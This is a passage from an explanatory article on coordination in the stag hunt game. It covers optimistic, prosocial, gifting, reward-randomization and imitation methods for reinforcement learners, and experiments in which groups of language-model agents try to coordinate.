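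The same persistence lowers the optimist's payoff when the partner really is unreliable. If the partner hunts stag only 20 per cent of the time, the optimist's estimate for stag settles around 3, although the true average is −0.6. The optimist therefore keeps hunting stag and earns 2.6 points less per round than it would by taking hares.

Optimism can also mislead an agent when rewards vary for reasons unrelated to its partner. Suppose a third action gives 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its reward averages 1 point, but an optimist with *k* at 0.1 values it at about 5.3, more than a share of the stag. The agent can't tell whether a reward was low because of bad luck or because its partner was exploring.

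Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. In a common version, each action has a temperature *T* that falls every time the agent takes that action, and the agent ignores a disappointing reward with probability 1 − exp(−*KT*), where *K* is a constant. If *K* is 1, it ignores 86 per cent of disappointing rewards at a temperature of 2 and about 10 per cent at 0.1. It eventually learns from average rewards, so it stops overvaluing a lottery with a rare prize. But if the temperature falls before the partner has become reliable, the agent goes back to hunting hare.

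Ganguly and colleagues argue that optimistic methods are good at discovering cooperation but lose it when the partner remains noisy. They did not test this on hysteretic or lenient learners, and the calculation for *k* = 0.1 suggests that agents that stay optimistic would keep cooperating. The claim is more plausible for lenient learners, whose tolerance runs out.

### Caring about the partner's reward

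A prosocial agent learns from a weighted sum of both rewards, (1 − *w*) × its own + *w* × its partner's. The weight *w* is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that values both rewards equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the basin of attraction of the joint hunt grows when either agent becomes more prosocial. A prosocial agent's critical belief is

*p*\* = ((*d* − *c*) − *w*(*b* − *c*)) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

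The value of *w* matters only when the two agents choose differently, because agents that make the same choice receive the same reward. The lone hunter then counts part of its partner's hare as its own reward, and the hare hunter counts part of the lone hunter's loss. In the running example with *w* at 0.5, both of these outcomes are worth 0 to a prosocial agent, and *p*\* falls from 4/7 to 2/7. A fine of 2 points on every hare would lower *p*\* by the same amount, but prosociality doesn't take any reward away from the agents.

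If a prosocial agent weights its own and its partner's payoffs equally, hunting stag is its better reply to a partner who chooses at random. This holds in every two-player stag hunt, however large the lone-hunter penalty. Half the time the two choose differently, and the agent values that outcome the same whichever of them hunted stag. The other half of the time they choose the same action, and the agent gets *a* if both hunt stag and *d*, which is smaller, if both take hares.

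One prosocial agent can also help a selfish partner. It needs less confidence in its partner to hunt, and the more often it hunts, the more its partner gains by joining in. The averaging rule still applies to policy gradient learners with equal noiseless steps, so they reach the joint hunt if their starting probabilities of hunting add up to more than the sum of their critical beliefs. The table gives the chance of success from random starts, with *w* at 0.5 for each prosocial agent.

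| Game | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, *c* = −2 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = −100, *d* = 1 | 0.02% | 14% | 53% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments with the one-shot game fit this broad pattern. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, but did not guarantee success.

Results on the boards were more mixed. Prosociality generally helped in Harvest, Escalation and the version of Pong. Making only one agent prosocial was enough to help in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt.

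Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what happens while the agents are still moving at random. In Harvest, they often come across mature plants, but in the Markov Stag Hunt, they mostly meet the stag alone. If the partner is equally likely to be on any square, a selfish agent loses points on average by stepping on the stag once the goring penalty exceeds about 0.2 points. Valuing both rewards equally raises that threshold only to about 0.4. If both agents are prosocial, however, the one further from the stag also has a reason to approach, because its partner's goring counts as its own loss.

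The payoffs may be another reason. Once *w* reaches (*d* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*), an agent has no reason to prefer the selfish action, whatever its partner does. Under the earlier estimate of Harvest's payoffs (*b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 0.5), a weight of 0.5 is enough. When *b* equals *d*, as it roughly does in the Markov Stag Hunt, *w* would have to be 1, which means the agent would ignore its own reward completely.

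Prosociality also did little in a weakest-link game with five players, even when all of them were prosocial. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received *A* times the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. If the other four each choose either 0 or 5 by tossing a coin, all of them choose 5 only one time in 16, so a selfish player should choose 5 only if *A* is above 16. Giving half the weight to the group's average reward lowers that limit to 9.6 because the player's own effort counts for less, but success still depends on all four other players choosing 5.

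To use this method, a designer must be able to change at least one agent's training signal and observe its partner's rewards. The method makes the lone-hunter penalty less of a deterrent, but it doesn't show agents how to find or catch a stag. A prosocial agent may also earn less for itself if its partner doesn't adapt. In the running example, when the partner hunts stag 40 per cent of the time, a prosocial agent hunts stag and averages 0.8 points for itself, though it could have had 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that including someone else's rewards can make the learning signal noisier.

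### Gifts between selfish agents

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left agents selfish but let them give away some of their reward, because a designer may not be able to make agents prosocial. In each round, an agent chose stag or hare and could also give its partner 10 points. With *a* = 2 and *b* = *d* = 1, the researchers trained independent deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, from 1,024 random starts in each condition.

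| Payoff for hunting alone | *p*\* | Joint hunt without gifts | Joint hunt with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when the penalty was large. In a ten-round game with a lone-hunter payoff of −6, where each agent saw the other's last move, gifts raised the success rate from 0 to 19.7 per cent. The small drop at −2 could be due to chance.

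An agent always earns more by making the same choice without giving a gift, so neither agent gives anything at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues proved that gifts add no new pure equilibria to the one-shot game. Gifts can only affect which equilibrium the agents reach, while the agents are still learning not to give.

Gifts don't change *p*\*, because an agent chooses whether to give before it knows what its partner will do in that round. A gift therefore adds 10 points to the partner's reward whether the partner hunted stag or took a hare. Wang and colleagues say that gifts reduce the risk of hunting, but the benefit must come from the learning process instead. Gifts may add so much noise to early rewards that the lone-hunter penalty has less influence on what the agents learn first. If each agent were equally likely to settle on either action, both would hunt stag a quarter of the time.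 That is close to the success rate with gifts, which stayed around a fifth whatever the penalty.

Gifting doesn't require control over the agents' preferences, but the designer has to add actions to the game and make rewards transferable. About four in five pairs still failed with gifting, so it is a much weaker remedy than making both agents prosocial.

### Training on other rewards

Restarting learners in a harsh stag hunt rarely succeeds, so Tang and colleagues change the payoffs at each restart, a method they call reward randomization. They draw *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at random between −1 and 1, train a pair on each set of payoffs, and then test every pair on the original game. They prove that with *N* draws, the chance of finding at least one pair that hunts stag together is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, or 99.4 per cent for ten draws. This bound doesn't depend on the original penalty, because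 the agents don't face it during this training.

The guarantee can be checked by counting cases. In a quarter of random draws, stag gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so both agents learn to hunt it. In another quarter, the agents do best by matching each other's choice, and by symmetry they settle on stag half the time. In the remaining draws, they do not both settle on stag. The success rate is therefore 3/8 per draw, slightly below the 40 per cent that the theorem implies, and the chance of at least one success in ten draws is 99.1 per cent. The shortfall hardly matters, given that restarting on the original payoffs can take thousands of attempts.

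On a board, the method changes only the rewards for events. In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues' game with a chasing monster, agents learned to hunt in versions without the penalty or the lure of apples, so the method can help both when agents avoid the hunt and when they fail to discover it. Random draws require only a list of events and a way to recognise a good result, whereas Yasir and colleagues had to choose the early rewards for their curriculum themselves.

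The best pair needs further training on the original rewards, because a strategy that works under altered rewards may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium of that game, so the pair should keep doing it if exploration is low enough.

Reward randomization assumes that the designer controls the rewards of both agents and can train many pairs in a simulator. An agent trained to hunt stag may still meet a partner that hunts hares. Tang and colleagues address this by training another agent against a random selection of the strategies they found. The agent isn't told which strategy it is facing, so it has to work this out from its partner's behaviour and adapt. This can't work in a one-shot game, where the agent must choose before seeing its partner act.

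### Learning from observed hunters

If a group already hunts stag, an agent can learn from its example. In 2018 Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed observationally augmented self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves but are also trained to match a small sample of actions recorded from an existing group. They found that a little imitation made agents much more likely to learn the group's convention, even where agents rarely learned it without imitation.

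In a simplified version, if all the recorded hunters chose stag, imitation gives the agent an extra push towards stag regardless of its current partner. In the running example, a push equivalent to 2 points would lower *p*\* from 4/7 to 2/7. On a board, the recordings can also show the agent where to wait and when to step onto the stag, which neither optimism nor prosociality can teach.

The agent doesn't need to influence the group it will join, but the designer needs recordings of that group and control over the agent's training. The method also copies whatever convention the group has, so if the recorded players take hares, it makes the agent less likely to hunt stag.

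## Larger groups and agents built on language models

Most of the hunts discussed so far needed only two agents. When a hunt needs a larger group and fails if anyone stays away, each hunter has to trust the others far more, even if the payoffs are the same.

Suppose a successful stag hunt gives each hunter 20, a failed one gives 0 and a hare gives 12. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 12/20, or 60 per cent. With one partner, this threshold is the critical belief *p*\*. With nine partners who decide independently and must all take part, each must hunt the stag with a probability of at least 0.6^(1/9), or about 94.5 per cent. In a group of 100, the figure is about 99.5 per cent.

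The hunt may also succeed without everyone taking part. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. If *M* of *N* agents are needed, whether hunting is worthwhile for an agent depends on the chance that at least *M* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 hunt. The table applies this condition to a group of ten with the same payoffs.

| Hunters needed out of ten | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
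|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required probability that each other agent hunts** | 94.5% | 85% | 75% | 43% | 10% |

The threshold also determines what untrained agents learn first. If each of the other nine agents hunts stag with probability one half, all nine join in only one round in 512. An agent that hunts stag therefore averages 0.04 when the hunt needs everyone, compared with 12 for hunting hare. When five hunters are enough, it succeeds about 75 per cent of the time and averages 14.9, so stag is the better choice from the start.

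These figures assume that the others decide independently. If the others always all made the same choice, 60 per cent confidence would be enough in a group of any size. That is unlikely among people, but it may be nearly true of several copies of one language model.

### Why large groups of people fail

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play the minimum-effort game for ten rounds, with effort ranging from 1 to 7. Each person earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. If 1 and 7 were the only choices, a person in a group of 15 should choose 7 only if each of the others is about 95 per cent likely to do so.

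Only 2 of the 107 participants started at 1, but from the fourth round on the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of participants were choosing it. With the same payoffs, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached 7. Someone in a pair who keeps choosing 7 can lead the other person to choose it too, but in a group of 15 this doesn't raise the lowest choice while even one other person chooses a lower number.

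### One prosocial agent in a network

A larger group can play the stag hunt as a set of two-player games. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five policy gradient learners on a network, where each agent chose stag or hare once per round and played that choice against all its neighbours. They used a star network, where four outer agents played only with the one at the centre, and a fully connected network, where everyone played with everyone.

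Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five agents would hunt stag, but a single prosocial agent had little influence in the fully connected network.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. A joint hunt gave a reward of 2 and a hare gave 1, so if hunting alone gave −2, *p*\* would be 0.75. An agent that averages its rewards over its neighbours should therefore hunt if it expects three-quarters of them to hunt, regardless of how many neighbours it has. An outer agent in the star has only the centre as a neighbour, so it should hunt if the centre always does. In the full network, one reliable hunter makes up only a quarter of each other agent's neighbours, and the remaining three must still hunt two-thirds of the time.

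Even five prosocial players coordinated poorly in their weak-link game. No position in that game gives a player this kind of influence, because any player can lower the group's minimum but cannot raise it alone.

### Agents that arrive with expectations

Unlike the learners discussed so far, agents built on language models play through text. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt, and the model writes its choice, often after some reasoning. In later rounds, the prompt also includes what happened in earlier ones. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so any adaptation is a response to this added text.

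The argument from basins of attraction only partly applies to these agents. A group can still drift towards stag or hare if its members respond to each other's past choices. But they needn't start near even odds, because their first choice depends on their training and on how the prompt describes the game, and no update rule pushes them towards whichever action has earned the higher payoff. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models in a game where the players' numbers had to add up to an unknown target. People's choices became steadier over time, whereas groups of models often failed to improve from one game to the next and changed their numbers too much.

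A few sentences of text can also change a model's expectations. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents play short social dilemmas, in which defection tended to prevail. Another model then wrote strategic lessons from the results, and these were added to the agents' prompts for a public goods game with punishment. Agents given the lessons earned an average of 154 tokens, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that had played the same earlier games but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned 251. The lessons themselves therefore lowered earnings, and many agents cited them as a reason to expect betrayal.

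### Ten copies of one model

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested the hunt that needs all ten agents, with payoffs of 20, 12 and 0. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and played 20 rounds. In the condition without peer information, agents couldn't see each other's individual choices, but they learned after each round whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had taken hares.

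Ilami and Heydari report the group's total reward, discounted by 5 per cent per round, but not how often agents chose stag. By this measure, ten agents that always hunted stag together would earn 2,566, and ten that always took hares would earn 1,540. Groups without peer information averaged 2,082, about halfway between the two. Ilami and Heydari call this near-optimal, which overstates the result, but it is much better than one would expect from independent learners that start at even odds.

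They then let agents see the past choices of particular peers. The average reward was 2,408 when every agent could see all the others, which was higher than with no information, but there was no significant trend across the seven amounts of information tested. A run with full information was slightly more likely to score below a run with none than above it. A few bad runs without information probably account for much of the difference between the averages.

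The agents tended to imitate the peers they could observe. An agent's shift towards stag was 66 percentage points greater when all the peers it observed had hunted stag in the previous round than when they had all hunted hare. The choices of agents it couldn't observe made almost no difference. Imitation was stronger in the stag hunt than in any of the five other games in the experiment, but it changed the outcome little because most groups were already inclined to hunt stag.

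That inclination could also lower their reward. In one condition, agents received a small amount of information, most of it late in the game. Their average reward was 1,247, which was lower than with a steady flow of information, though the difference could be due to chance. They would have earned more by always taking hares, which means many of them must have kept hunting stag when others didn't. Independent learners fail differently, because they soon give up on unsuccessful hunts.

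The prompt may have encouraged this persistence. It included the claim that by coordinating on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". It also specified that at least ten agents had to hunt, but not that the group had exactly ten members. An agent that assumed the group was larger would have had less reason to expect one absentee to make the hunt fail.

### Four models and one word

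Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt needed all four players, with payoffs of 10 for success, 0 for failure and 3 for a hare. Hunting the stag was therefore worthwhile only if an agent believed that each of the others would do so with a probability of at least 67 per cent, a far lower threshold than in the ten-agent game. Yet groups of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 had a cooperation rate of zero. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, reached 52 per cent.

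The prompt described taking hares as the "safe, low-risk outcome" and instructed agents to consider the risk of failing to coordinate. This wording could explain why these agents did worse than Ilami and Heydari's, but the models also differed, and there is no guarantee that four different models in a group will reason alike.

The gap between the mixed groups and the pairs is harder to explain. The published prompt doesn't tell agents which models they are playing with. If the rate counts individual choices, all four models must have taken hares in the first round, before they knew anything about each other. Regrouping them shouldn't have changed their first choices. So either the rate counts successful hunts, or the two conditions differed in some other way.

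When each agent could broadcast one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent in the mixed groups and 100 per cent in the pairs. In cooperative rounds, 73 per cent of the messages were "stag". Agents could lie but had no reason to, because a hare was worth 3 whatever the others did. Madmoun and Lahlou report that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed identical patterns, but they tested those models in the public goods game.

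### Hunts with two players

In the two-player games of Liu and colleagues, two copies of the same model played each other, and each scored 4 for a successful stag hunt, 2 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt. Five of the seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the maximum of 4 in every round. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.64 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.56.

However, these games were easy because the prompt asked agents to help the group reach the "best equilibrium", and the second player saw the first player's choice before making its own. The experiment's settings also included games in which one hunter was enough, and the results may include some of these games.

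| Experiment | Agents | Payoffs: success, hare, failure | Trust needed in each other agent | Result without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilami and Heydari | Ten copies of one model | 20, 12, 0 | 94.5% | 81% of maximum reward |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Four different models | 10, 3, 0 | 67% | 0% cooperation |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Two same-family pairs | 10, 3, 0 | 67% | 52% cooperation |
| Liu and colleagues | Two copies of one model | 4, 2, 0 | 50% at most | 89–100% of maximum reward |

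The required trust doesn't predict these results well. Group size may still affect how language models behave, but to test this, an experiment would have to vary group size while keeping the model and prompt the same.

The choice of model can make a large difference. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested groups of identical models in a weakest-link game and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned exactly 5 every time, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. The roles that a prompt assigns also matter. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities cooperated 53 per cent of the time in a two-player stag hunt, and "feeling" types cooperated more often than "thinking" types.

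A model's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to how well it coordinates. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, while coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent. The coordination rate pools several games, so it may hide larger differences between models in risky games like the stag hunt.

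### Reasoning about the partner or reciting a textbook

The training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of the stag hunt. A model that chooses stag may have predicted that its partner will too, or it may have recognised the game and repeated a familiar answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook answer is to defect, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that most models did so when they were given only the payoffs. Textbooks describe two equilibria for the stag hunt, so recognising the game doesn't determine which action a model chooses, and the choice may depend on the wording of the prompt.

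Wording affects choices in games with fixed payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raised cooperation by 31 percentage points. The estimate pools three models and four games, including the stag hunt, and relies on reconstructed results from earlier work. This effect doesn't prove that the models are reciting learned answers, because a friend may be more likely to cooperate than a business rival.

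In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of reasoning. They gave models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their partner was to them. In the stag hunt, the score affected choices mostly when it was low. This makes sense if models treat the score as the probability that the partner will make the same choice, as some did in their written reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, stag would then be the better choice at any score above 57 per cent, so only lower scores would give a reason to switch to hare. But Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, so they were reasoning from the number in the prompt whether or not it carried any information about the partner.

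Liu and colleagues compared agents' choices with a rule that estimates from the others' reports how likely they are to hunt, and chooses stag if that probability is high enough. Versions of the rule matched 83 to 85 per cent of choices overall, but only about 62 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The overall match is consistent with agents reasoning about their partners, but copying what most others have done would often lead to the same choices.

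A language model may correctly predict what its partner will do and still choose badly. Independent learners can't fail in this way because they make no separate prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a different coordination game, in which GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating choices when asked but didn't act on the prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured an action because it was labelled A, and that this bias shrank when the prompt spelled out their beliefs about the opponent.

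Time to reason may help connect the two. In matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models answering immediately responded little to a change in their opponent's prize. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they faced unfamiliar opponents, developed distinct styles and explained how they were adapting. A stag hunt experiment could test more directly whether models reason by removing the familiar names and varying the payoffs so that *p*\* changes while the wording stays the same. The prompt in *Rationality Check!* (2025) removes the familiar names by calling the actions F and J.

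Stating a discount factor γ in the prompt also tests whether language models use what they read. For an independent learner, γ is part of the update rule, but for a language model it is only a statement about how much future rewards count. In the donation game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, cooperation rose most with the stated γ in reasoning models, whose reasoning about long-term returns explicitly included the discount factor. But giving in that game always lowers the donor's immediate payoff, whereas hunting stag with a partner who does the same does not, so a higher stated γ might not make models more likely to hunt stag.
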